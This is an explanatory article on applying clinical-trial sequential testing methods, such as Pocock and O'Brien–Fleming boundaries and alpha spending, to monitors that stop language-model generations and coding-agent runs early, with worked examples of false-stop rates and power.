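# Sequential testing for stopping AI generations and agent runs early

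## What is being tested when a generation or agent run is stopped early?

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for analyzing data repeatedly as they arrive. Abraham Wald and his colleagues developed it in the United States during the Second World War to make industrial quality control cheaper, and medical researchers later adopted it to end clinical trials once the results were clear enough. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem. A language model writes a long answer piece by piece, and an agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files and call other programs) works through a task in dozens of steps. Some of this work is on course to fail well before it ends. A monitor can stop it early, but the decision rests on incomplete evidence, and each additional check adds another chance of error.

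*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that have up to 100 steps to fix a bug. The monitor is a small language model that scores the run at step 5 and every three steps after that. It takes the step number and the three latest actions with their results, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means failure looks more likely. The run ends if the number reaches a fixed threshold.

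Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent gets three bugs in turn (the scores are invented). On the first bug, it edits the wrong file, its tests fail, and it edits the same file again. The scores are 0.45 at step 5, 0.62 at step 8 and 0.84 at step 11, where the monitor ends the run. This is a correct stop, because the agent would otherwise have continued for another sixty steps and submitted a patch that doesn't work. On the second bug, the agent breaks something at step 7. At the step 8 check, the screen is full of error messages, the score is 0.83, and the run ends. This is a false stop, because the agent would have undone the change two steps later and fixed the bug by step 16. On the third bug, the agent opens sensible files, writes a neat patch and passes its own tests, and no score goes above 0.5. But the patch overlooks a case that the final, hidden tests cover, so this is a missed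 failure and the monitor has saved no steps.

Nobody watching the second run live would have known that anything had gone wrong, because a stopped run has no outcome. Researchers get around this with replay, in which they record runs to the end and then work out where the monitor would have stopped them. Liang and colleagues did this for 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a fix works. Of these, 306 succeeded and 119 failed. Based on the percentages they report, the monitor would have stopped six of the failures and missed the other 113, and it would have stopped three of the successes by mistake.

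### Prefixes, scores and looks

A *run* is one complete generation or agent trajectory, from the prompt to the final output. The *prefix* is the part of the run produced so far. A *verifier score* is a number that a separate model or program gives the prefix to rate its quality or prospects. A *look* is one occasion when the monitor compares that score with a threshold, and the *boundary* is the set of thresholds for all the looks. In the coding example the boundary is flat, meaning the threshold is the same at every look, but the threshold can vary between looks.

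Scores come from several kinds of verifier, which differ in price and in what they need beforehand. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning, most often in mathematics. Training one usually requires labels for individual steps, which *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) notes are expensive to collect. A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives the prefix and a question in plain words, and it needs no further training. Liang and colleagues asked their judges for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the run would ultimately fail if the agent continued as it had been. Each check by a GPT judge cost 9 to 74 times as much as a check by their own small monitor.

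That monitor is a small trained model, a kind that takes less compute to run. It is trained on excerpts from finished runs, and every excerpt from a failed run gets the label "abort", however reasonable the agent's work looked at the time. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters in a similar way. They also added labels for how many of the initially failing tests that the fix should make pass already pass at each point.

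For harmful text, the verifier is typically a *safety classifier*, and a run counts as "successful" if it is harmless. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier Llama Guard on conversations after each turn, and another classifier after each token, the word fragment in which a model writes. On mathematics problems, they also tried the signal that takes the least computation, the probabilities that the generating model itself assigned to its tokens. When about 30% of correct solutions were wrongly flagged, a PRM caught more than 90% of the incorrect ones, and the token probabilities caught about half.

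The goals of stopping early also vary. Liang and colleagues want to pay less for each solved task. Schirmer and colleagues also want users to see less of a harmful answer before it stops. Wang and colleagues want to use the saved effort for a second attempt, which can reuse code edits from the first.

When a stopped run is retried, the benefit of stopping depends heavily on how likely the retry is to succeed. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget. A fresh attempt gets only the remaining 55,000 and has to explore the code again. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) calculates that a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90% can lower the success rate by five percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on the retry's chance of success. To see how both figures arise, suppose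 that 50 of 100 runs would succeed and 50 would fail, and that the monitor is right about 90% of each group. It stops 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If retries never work, stopping loses five successes. If they work 80% of the time, the 50 retries produce 40 successes, a net gain of 35.

### The hypothesis and the two errors

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. For a monitor, the natural choice is "this run will succeed", and stopping the run means rejecting that hypothesis. A false stop is a *type I error* (rejecting a true null hypothesis), and a missed failure is a *type II error* (keeping a false one).

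Sadhuka and colleagues make this precise by treating the scores of a run as one sequence. Successful runs produce sequences with one distribution and unsuccessful runs produce sequences with another, and the monitor has to decide, from the part of the sequence it has so far, which distribution the run came from. If a high score means danger, the two error rates are:

> False-stop rate = P(the score reaches the threshold at *some* look | the run would succeed)
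>
> Missed-failure rate = P(the score stays below the threshold at *every* look | the run would fail)

One minus the missed-failure rate is the *power*, the share of failing runs that the monitor stops before they end.

The most important words in these definitions are "some" and "every". A single crossing ends the run, whereas after a look without a crossing, the monitor can still catch a failing run at a later look. It therefore makes little sense to quote an error rate per look. Suppose each look has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a good run. Under the schedule above, a 100-step agent run has 32 looks. If these were independent, a good run would survive all of them with probability 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%, so the false-stop rate would be 81%. If the looks always agreed with one another, the rate would stay at 5%. Real scores presumably fall somewhere in between. More looks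 also give the monitor more chances to catch a failure, so choosing the number of looks requires considering both errors.

The false-stop rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops, so it can be tiny even when a large share of the stops are mistakes. In the replay on SWE-bench Verified it was 1.0%, yet three of the nine stopped runs would have succeeded. Power doesn't depend on when the monitor detects a failure, so a monitor that recognises every failure at the last step has perfect power but saves almost nothing. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also report the detection delay, the average fraction of a run completed when a correct alarm comes.

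The choice of null hypothesis determines which error rate the designer can limit. If the null is "this run will succeed", the designer limits how often successful runs are stopped, and the power to detect failures depends on the scores. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the hypotheses can be swapped to limit missed failures instead. The first arrangement seems right for saving compute, because a run whose failure goes undetected uses no more compute than it would have without a monitor. The swap deserves serious thought for a monitor that looks for dangerous text.

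### The same test in a clinical trial

Clinical trials have dealt with repeated looks for decades, and most of the parts correspond.

| Clinical trial | AI run |
|---|---|
| Patients' results come in | The model produces steps or tokens |
| Interim analysis | Look |
| Test statistic | Verifier score, or a quantity computed from the scores so far |
| Null hypothesis: the treatment has no effect | Null hypothesis: this run will succeed |
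| Type I error: accepting a useless treatment | Type I error: stopping a run that would have succeeded |
| Type II error: missing a treatment that works | Type II error: letting a failing run go to its end |

Clinical trials also count errors in the same way. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) defines a trial's type I error as the probability, when the treatment has no effect, that the test statistic reaches its critical value at one or more looks. This is equivalent to the false-stop rate for generations and agent runs.

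However, the labels are reversed, which causes confusion. The FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) distinguishes stopping for efficacy, when there is compelling evidence that the treatment works, from stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show that it does. An efficacy stop is good news because it rejects the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. A monitor's stop also rejects a null hypothesis, but that hypothesis is that all is well, so the stop is bad news. Its purpose is much closer to that of a futility stop, since both end something that will probably not succeed.

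But consider what happens when giving up is the wrong decision. A trial team that abandons a treatment that works has made a type II error. A monitor that abandons a run that would have worked has made a type I error. The blunder is the same and the label is the opposite one, because the two null hypotheses point in opposite directions. A monitor's stop therefore behaves like an efficacy stop in the error accounting: each look uses up some of the permitted type I error. Anyone who wants to borrow a formula that limits false stops has to go to the efficacy boundaries of trials, even though the job sounds like futility. (Monitoring for harmful text has a closer relative in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials, also lists safety among the reasons for interim analyses, meaning evidence that the treatment raises the risk of harm.)

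Whether a drug works is settled before the first patient enrols, and each patient adds information about it. A run differs in a way the table doesn't show, because its outcome may not be settled at step 5. Language models usually pick their next words partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to success on one continuation and failure on another. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a run labelled a failure in their training data might have recovered if it had continued differently. "This run will succeed" is therefore a prediction about a future event, and even a perfect verifier could be justifiably unsure of it.

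### Why a good ranking gives no threshold

Research on verifiers mostly reports how well they rank runs by risk. The usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successful runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the failing run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

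Halving all four scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5, which used to stop two runs, now stops none. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the right threshold depends on where the scores of good runs lie. The AUROC can also make a monitor look better than it is. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a score that reflects only how hard an issue is will rank runs well across a whole benchmark, even if it gives every attempt at the same issue the same number.

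A calibrated score does not guarantee a low false-stop rate. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the runs with a predicted success probability of 0.3 succeed. Suppose 30% of runs on a benchmark succeed, and a verifier gives every run 0.3 at every look. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that stops runs below 0.4 stops all of them, including those that would have succeeded, so the false-stop rate is 100%. Sadhuka and colleagues saw a milder case with the unadjusted scores of a prompted judge on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They stopped runs whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 0.4, aiming for a false-stop rate of at most 40%, but the actual rate was 60%.

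A threshold has to be set using the whole-run definition. Liang and colleagues took the highest failure score that each of 90 successful runs reached at any look, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of the runs, four of the 90, would have crossed it. They then applied the same threshold to two other collections of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and part of SWE-bench Pro. The scores ranked runs almost equally well on both, with AUCs of 0.622 and 0.614 (computed among excerpts at similar levels of spending), but the false-stop rate was 1.0% on the first and 27.8% on the second. Run length may explain part of the difference, since the median successful run took 13 steps on the first collection and 16 on the second, which meant three looks and four. The scores of successful runs may also have shifted between the two collections.

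## How do clinical trials set a threshold for each interim look?

Suppose a trial compares a placebo with a drug that does nothing. At the end, the statisticians calculate a test statistic, Z, by dividing the difference between the two groups by how much such differences typically vary by chance. Because the drug has no effect, Z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it lands above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of such trials. A team that uses 1.96 as its threshold in a single analysis therefore accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The risk grows if the team also applies 1.96 at every interim look.

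Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out the mathematics of repeated looks in 1969, and McPherson explained the problem to doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. Testing at the usual 5% level at each of ten looks produces a false positive in nearly 20% of trials of a useless treatment. Using a level of 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives an example of such a false positive from a simulated trial. Patients in both groups had the same 30% chance of success. After 143 patients per group, about 41% of the way through, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatment has no effect) was 0.042, so a team using a 5% threshold would have wrongly concluded that the treatment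 had an effect. The difference had not been significant one patient per group earlier. At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.212.

### Why ten looks do not give ten times the error

Ten looks produce a false positive in about 20% of trials. The rate would be about 40% if the looks were independent, but each look reuses the data from earlier looks.

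Even one interim look raises the false positive rate. Take 10,000 trials of useless drugs, each with one look halfway and one at the end. At each look, 500 trials have a test statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction. About 170 trials are beyond it at both looks, so about 830 different trials produce a false positive, or 8.3% instead of 5%. If the looks were independent, only 25 trials would be beyond it both times, and 975 would produce a false positive. The overlap is larger because half of the final data were already there at the halfway look.

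| Equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level | False positives if looks were independent | Actual false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% |

The overlap has an exact form. In a review of the field, DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, split the patients into equal groups that arrive one after another. Each new group yields its own statistic, Z\*, and the statistic at look k combines all the groups so far:

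> Z(k) = (Z\*(1) + Z\*(2) + … + Z\*(k)) / √k

Dividing by √k keeps the standard deviation at 1. Looks j and k, with j the earlier one, have the first j groups in common, so their covariance is j/(√j × √k), and since both statistics have a standard deviation of 1, this is also their correlation:

> correlation between Z(j) and Z(k) = √(j/k) = √(t_j/t_k)

Here t is the *information fraction*, the share of the trial's planned statistical information that the team has collected by that look. In a trial with ten looks, the results at the first and second looks have a correlation of 0.71, and those at the ninth and tenth have a correlation of 0.95. The last few looks therefore add little risk of a new false positive, because their results are usually close to those of the look before.

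This is also why the crudest correction, dividing 5% equally among ten looks, is stricter than necessary. It gives a level of 0.5% per look, which keeps the overall false-positive rate within 5% however the looks are related. McPherson's 1.07% takes the overlap between looks into account, so it can be about twice as lenient and still keep the overall rate at 5%.

### Three boundaries for five looks

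A trial can use the same significance level at every look, or it can be strict early and lenient late, or the reverse, as long as the chance of at least one false crossing across all looks is 5%. The table shows three widely used boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced analyses, the last at the planned end. The trial stops if the absolute value of Z reaches the threshold.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
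|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.5 |
| 5 (final) | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Stuart Pocock's boundary (1977) has the same threshold at every look, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.016. Of the three, it gives a treatment with a large effect the best chance of an early stop, so it does the most to spare patients from staying on the worse treatment. The drawback is that if a trial runs to its last patient and finishes with Z = 2.2, the result isn't significant, though it would have been without the earlier looks.

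Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979) avoided most of that price. Their threshold at look k of K is a constant times √(K/k), and for five looks the constant is 2.04. The formula is easier to understand if one multiplies Z(k) by √k, which gives back the plain running total Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k). On that scale the threshold is 4.56 at every look. The first fifth of the patients would have to produce the whole 4.56 on their own, which a useless drug manages about once in 200,000 trials. By the final look, an average of 0.91 per group is enough. The final threshold of 2.04 is so close to 1.96 that, according to DeMets and Lan, the trial needs hardly any more patients than one without interim looks. (How much power each boundary costs is the subject of the next section.)

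The third boundary, from J. L. Haybittle and from Richard Peto and colleagues, needs almost no calculation. The team uses a very high threshold at every interim look and the ordinary threshold at the end. DeMets and Lan give 3.5 as the interim threshold, while Ciolino and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001, which corresponds to 3.29. The overall error rate rises slightly above 5%. Even if no two looks ever gave a false positive in the same trial, four interim looks at 3.5 would add less than 0.2 percentage points, and four at a p-value of 0.001 would add 0.4. Readers can interpret the final analysis as if the interim looks had never happened.

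The three boundaries have practically the same false-positive rate, but they can stop the same trial at different looks. Suppose Z is 1.5, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 at the five looks. Pocock's boundary stops the trial at the second look, and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary stops it at the third. Under Haybittle–Peto, the trial runs to the end and counts as a success.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT), which began in the late 1970s, shows why many teams came to prefer strict early thresholds. It randomly assigned 3,837 patients who had had a heart attack to the drug propranolol or a placebo, and compared deaths in the two groups. The trial's statisticians took the O'Brien–Fleming boundary from a prepublication copy of the paper. According to DeMets and Lan, they chose it because it required no more patients than the trial already planned to enrol and because it made it hard to stop early.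 Early in a trial there are few deaths to count, the first patients may not resemble later ones, and random assignment may not yet have balanced the two groups. BHAT planned seven analyses. The test statistic came close to the threshold at the fifth and reached 2.82 at the sixth, against a threshold of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early.

### Alpha spending

BHAT also exposed a weakness in these boundaries. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds are designed for a fixed number of looks with equal amounts of new data between them, but BHAT's monitoring board met when its members' calendars allowed, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. Critics also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth, or another one a month after the sixth, since the tables of thresholds didn't cover additional looks.

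Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a solution in 1983. Instead of fixing the thresholds in advance, the team fixes the rate at which it may use up its permitted error. It chooses an increasing function α(t) of the information fraction, with α(0) = 0 and α(1) = α, the total. α(t) is the probability that a trial of a useless treatment has crossed a threshold by the time it has a fraction t of its information. At each look the team then solves for the threshold c_k that uses up exactly the amount that has become available since the last look:

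> P(no crossing at looks 1 to k−1, and |Z(k)| ≥ c_k) = α(t_k) − α(t_{k−1})

The probability on the left assumes that the treatment has no effect. Adding these equations over all the looks gives α(1) = α, which proves that the method controls the error rate. The equation for look k doesn't depend on the timing or number of later looks, so the team doesn't have to fix either in advance.

Two spending functions roughly reproduce the classical boundaries:

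> O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)
>
> Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below x, and z_{α/2} is the ordinary two-sided threshold, 1.96 when α is 0.05. With that total, the functions give these values:

| Information fraction t | O'Brien–Fleming type: spent so far | New at this look | Pocock type: spent so far | New at this look |
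|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |
| 0.50 | 0.0056 | 0.0055 | 0.0310 | 0.0131 |
| 0.75 | 0.0236 | 0.0181 | 0.0414 | 0.0104 |
| 1.00 | 0.0500 | 0.0264 | 0.0500 | 0.0086 |

The O'Brien–Fleming-type formula gives the chance that a team has stopped by time t if it watches the running total continuously and stops when the total touches a fixed level of 1.96. The total is scaled so that its standard deviation at time t is √t. Once the total has touched the level, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time. The chance of having touched it by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time t, which gives the formula above, 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t)). O'Brien and Fleming had proposed a constant level for the running total at separate looks. The Pocock-type function is a convenient curve that starts at 0, ends at α and produces nearly constant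 thresholds.

For the same 10,000 trials of useless drugs, with a look at each quarter, the total allowance is 500 false positives, and the Pocock-type function allows 179 of them by the first look. The threshold for that look is 2.37, because 1.79% of standard normal values are above 2.37 or below −2.37.

By the second look the allowance has grown to 310, so 131 more trials may cross. The right threshold is again about 2.37. Close to 180 of the 10,000 trials would be beyond it at the second look, but nearly 50 of those had already crossed at the first, leaving about 131 new ones. A threshold of 2.48, which 1.31% of values exceed, would be too high. Some of the trials beyond it would also have stopped at the first look, so fewer than 131 new ones would cross, leaving part of the allowance unused. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 2.36 at the third look and 2.35 at the last.

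Statistical software finds these thresholds by numerical integration, using the correlations between looks. An analyst can also find them by simulating many trials with no treatment effect, removing those that crossed the threshold at an earlier look, ranking the rest by the size of Z at the current look, and setting the threshold so that the permitted number of trials lie above it.

Software packages differ in how they treat the two directions. If the O'Brien–Fleming-type function spends the full 0.05 across both directions together, the first threshold at t = 0.25 is 3.92. If it spends 0.025 in each direction separately, the first threshold is 4.33. Both versions keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but a protocol that specifies only "O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, 5%" doesn't determine the thresholds.

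DeMets and Lan also list α × t^θ, which spends the error evenly when θ is 1 and saves more for later as θ grows, and an exponential family, α × (1 − e^(−γt))/(1 − e^(−γ)), in which the constant γ similarly controls when the error is spent.

### What the choice of function decides

The choice of spending function can determine whether a trial stops early. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that tested mechanical clot removal added to standard care. It planned to enroll 690 patients, with interim looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. The p-value thresholds were 0.0125, 0.0161 and 0.0203 at the interim looks and 0.0248 at the final analysis. The first threshold is a quarter of 5%, which is what even spending allows a quarter of the way through. At the first look, with 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004 and the trial stopped. Under the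 O'Brien–Fleming-type function, the first threshold would have been about 0.0001 and the trial would have continued.

By the time the trial stopped, it had enrolled 221 patients, 47 more than the interim analysis included. The analysis of all 221 gave nearly the same estimate (an odds ratio of 2.28 instead of 2.24), with a p-value of 0.001. This is reassuring about the decision to stop early, though so few extra patients can't tell us much about what the result would have been with the 469 who were never enrolled.

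Flexible timing is more often used to handle small changes in schedule. Suppose a protocol plans a single interim look at 50% of the information, with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, but the analysis happens at 53%. The available error rises from 0.0056 to 0.0071, and the threshold falls from 2.77 to 2.69. The team only has to recalculate the threshold to keep the guarantee on the overall error rate.

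Flexibility mattered more in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose monitoring board could review the data at unscheduled times. The trial's spending function resembled the O'Brien–Fleming type but was less strict early on. The drugs were harmful, and the trial stopped with less than 10% of the expected events. DeMets and Lan suggest planning two looks in the first half of a trial, which they think are enough to catch a serious problem or an unexpectedly large benefit, and then two or three more at equal intervals.

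### Boundaries as guidelines

In all these trials, a committee of independent experts recommended whether to stop the trial, and a crossed threshold was one of several things it considered. The BHAT board discussed at length whether to continue after the sixth analysis, because the data showed a benefit over three years but did not establish whether patients should take the drug for five years or longer.

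If a board continues a trial after a crossing, the false-positive rate can only fall, since some trials that would have counted as false positives might no longer do so. DeMets and Lan describe how the team can recover the error that the ignored threshold used up, by replacing the past thresholds with infinity and recalculating the future ones. A board can also stop a trial before any crossing, for instance because of side effects or results from another trial, but then the team can't claim a significant benefit.

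The FDA's draft E20 guideline states that sponsors should specify stopping boundaries in advance to control the type I error, but it recommends no particular statistical method. It permits methods that let an interim analysis happen somewhat earlier or later than planned. It also warns that early stopping distorts the estimated benefit, because trials are more likely to stop when the data are extreme, and it recommends estimates that correct for this. There is usually a limit on how early a look should occur, the guideline notes, because a trial that stops after a few patients has gathered little evidence about safety.

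E20 still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. The Assembly of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules, released it for consultation in June 2025. The FDA published it that September with the label "Not for implementation", and the Federal Register notice (2025) set a comment deadline of 1 December 2025. The Assembly has since adopted other guidelines. It approved an annex on good clinical practice at its June 2026 meeting, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* from Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. In November 2026 the ICH announced that it had adopted a guideline on how long medicines stay stable, according to *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory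 staff.

### What the error guarantee assumes

The 5% guarantee is calculated from a description of how Z behaves when the treatment has no effect, so it is only as accurate as that description.

Alpha spending lets a team look at any time, but *the schedule must not react to the results*. The threshold calculation for a look at 53% assumes that the look would have happened whatever the data showed. If someone follows the results daily and calls an official meeting whenever Z is high, the trial has many more looks than the calculation includes.

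Spending functions assume that the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results, but trials with smooth spending functions tolerate modest violations of this assumption. DeMets and Lan report that they studied teams that more than double the frequency of looks once a strong trend appears, and that the effect on the overall error was very small with either of the two common spending functions. Michael Proschan and colleagues examined the worst case and found that deliberately timing looks to exploit the method can double the error rate, but only with an unusual spending function. With the common ones, it raised the error no more than could reasonably happen by accident. The risk is greatest when the function rises steeply just after a look, because a short delay then makes a lot of additional error available.

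The team also needs *a known information scale*, because it has to know what fraction t of the total information it has collected to read α(t) off the curve. When a trial compares averages, t is the number of patients observed divided by the number planned. When it compares survival, t depends on deaths instead, so 100 deaths out of an expected 400 give t = 0.25, even if most of the patients have already enrolled.

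The expected total can be wrong. Suppose the team expects 400 deaths but only 200 will occur. At 100 deaths, the true fraction is 0.5, but the team calculates 0.25. With O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, it then spends an error probability of 0.0001 when it could have spent 0.0056. This is too cautious, but the team can still spend the rest at the end. The correlation between two looks depends only on the ratio of the information at each, here the ratio of deaths, which the team can observe without knowing the final total. An honest mistake about the total therefore mainly affects when the team can spend its error. Revising the total because of the treatment results is more dangerous, since this brings back the problem of a schedule that depends on the data.

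Finally, the usual calculation relies on *approximately normal statistics with independent increments*. Independent increments mean that, if the treatment has no effect, the change in the running total between two looks can't be predicted from the data so far. This normally holds when each look adds new patients. With a useless drug, the next hundred patients are as likely to favour the placebo as the drug, whatever the last hundred showed. The property is less obvious when the same patients contribute data at several looks. BHAT compared survival with the logrank test, which follows patients over time. Its statisticians used the O'Brien–Fleming boundary believing it would apply, and other researchers proved only later that it did.

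If the increments are not independent, the spending equation still holds, but √(t_j/t_k) no longer gives the correlation. This can happen in trials that measure each patient repeatedly and compare rates of change. The team then has to either work out how the statistics at different looks depend on one another and use a more complicated integration, or estimate the thresholds by simulation.

The normal approximation is least accurate at early looks, when samples are small and strict boundaries depend on the far tails. After a few dozen observations, an average over patients is close to normal near its centre, but the far tails need many more. The first O'Brien–Fleming threshold in a five-look trial, 4.56, corresponds to a probability of about 0.000005. With a handful of deaths in each group, the true probability could easily be several times larger or smaller. This barely matters in a trial,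 because even ten times that probability is a tiny part of 5%. The same relative error at a later look, where the spending function makes one or two percentage points available, would break the 5% guarantee.

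## What do early looks cost in missed failures?

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries both hold false positives to 5%, but Pocock's misses more treatments that work. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug with a single analysis at the end. When the drug works, the final Z averages 3.24, and in 10% of trials it falls below the usual threshold of 1.96. With five looks and Pocock's boundary, whose final threshold is 2.41, the same trial has a power of about 83% (interpolated from the tables in Zhang's lecture slides, *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*), so it misses about 17% of useful drugs instead of 10%. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary it misses about 11%.

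For an AI monitor, failing runs take the place of useful drugs, so the same arithmetic gives the number of missed failures.

### Why each look has a price

If the total false-positive rate is fixed, allowing some false positives at an early look leaves fewer for the other looks. Their thresholds rise, and the trial misses effective drugs whose results lie between the old threshold and the new one. The early look catches some effective drugs, but in a trial these can't make up for the loss, because the final statistic already contains all the early data. Power is therefore always highest when the whole error allowance is kept for the final look. University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a given error rate.

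The slides also give limits on the loss of power. Power with interim looks can't exceed power without them, and it can't be lower than the chance of crossing the final threshold alone. In the example, Z exceeds Pocock's threshold of 2.41 in 80% of trials of the useful drug, so power under his boundary must be between 80% and 90%. The final O'Brien–Fleming threshold is 2.04, which narrows the range to 88–90%.

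### Paying with a larger trial

Trial teams usually buy the lost power back by planning for more patients. The *inflation factor* is the maximum sample of a trial with interim looks divided by the sample that a single analysis would need for the same error rate and power. Zhang gives these values for a two-sided 5% error rate and 90% power:

| Looks, including the last | Pocock: maximum sample | O'Brien–Fleming: maximum sample | O'Brien–Fleming: average sample if the drug works |
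|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.75 |

In an example from the University of Washington slides, a trial that needs 165 patients per group without interim looks needs 168 with four O'Brien–Fleming-type looks and 195 with four Pocock-type looks.

Pocock's boundary requires a larger maximum sample than O'Brien–Fleming's, but its trials often stop sooner. With five looks at a drug that works, a Pocock trial uses on average 68% of the single-analysis sample, 7 percentage points less than the 75% for O'Brien–Fleming. If the drug does nothing, nearly every trial runs to its maximum, and Pocock's boundary then uses 18 points more. It therefore uses fewer patients overall only if roughly seven in ten of the drugs tested work. Zhang notes that most trials have historically failed to show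 a significant difference, which favours the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

The estimated saving varies with the design. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, puts the typical expected sample at 60% to 70% of the single-analysis sample. He also shows that each added look saves less, using designs that can stop for futility as well and averaging over drugs that work and drugs that don't. The best two-look design needs 73% of the single-analysis sample on average, the best five-look design 59%, and the best twenty-look design 52%. Meanwhile, the maximum sample grows from 1.13 to 1.38 to 1.8 times the single-analysis sample. A five-look design with a maximum of only 1.05 times that sample still lowers the average to 65%.

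Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive designs in critical care trials*, simulated trials modelled on two large intensive-care studies, with one, two, four or nine interim looks. When the treatment worked, the expected sample size fell by about 27% to 53%, depending on the method and the number of looks. More looks led to more correct early decisions, but also to more incorrect ones, such as abandoning a treatment that worked.

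A trial can make up for early looks by enrolling another 30 patients per group, but an AI monitor can't collect more data once the model finishes its answer or the agent runs out of steps. Unless the developer finds a better verifier, a monitor that takes early looks will miss more failures.

### The schedule with the smallest expected sample

Spending functions are convenient curves, and nothing guarantees that they stop trials as early as possible. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, let a computer choose the thresholds instead. They simulated 2,000 sequences of test statistics with no effect and 2,000 with the expected effect. An optimisation program then searched for the thresholds that minimised the average sample in the second set while keeping false positives in the first within the limit. (Mixed-integer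 programming can handle this because each simulated trial either crosses a threshold or doesn't, which the program represents as a 1 or a 0.)

Their main simulation used a one-sided test at the 5% level, with a maximum of 100 observations, a true effect of half a standard deviation, and three, five or seven equally spaced looks. With three looks, the optimised schedule used 0.0449 of the 0.05 error budget at the first look, while the Pocock-type function used 0.0226. The optimised schedule needed 38.2 observations on average, against 40.1 for the Pocock type and 50.2 for the O'Brien–Fleming type. With five looks, the averages were 30.2, 33.1 and 45.2.

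The apparently strong case for spending early depends heavily on the setting. Ham and colleagues effectively switched off the limit on missed effects, and spending early could hardly reduce power in this simulation. An effect of half a standard deviation needs only 35 observations for 90% power in a single analysis, and the first of the three looks comes after 33. The optimised schedule amounts to running an almost complete trial by the first look and keeping the other 67 observations in reserve. At the final look, Z averages 5, so even a threshold of 3 would miss only about 2% of real effects.

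The advantage was smaller when Ham and colleagues applied the method to data from a real trial of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Over 2,000 random orderings of the patients, the optimised thresholds needed an average of 2,491 patients to reach significance, 7% fewer than the 2,666 needed with O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds. The optimisation also used the effect seen in the complete data, which no team has in advance. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule is optimal only for the effect it assumes.

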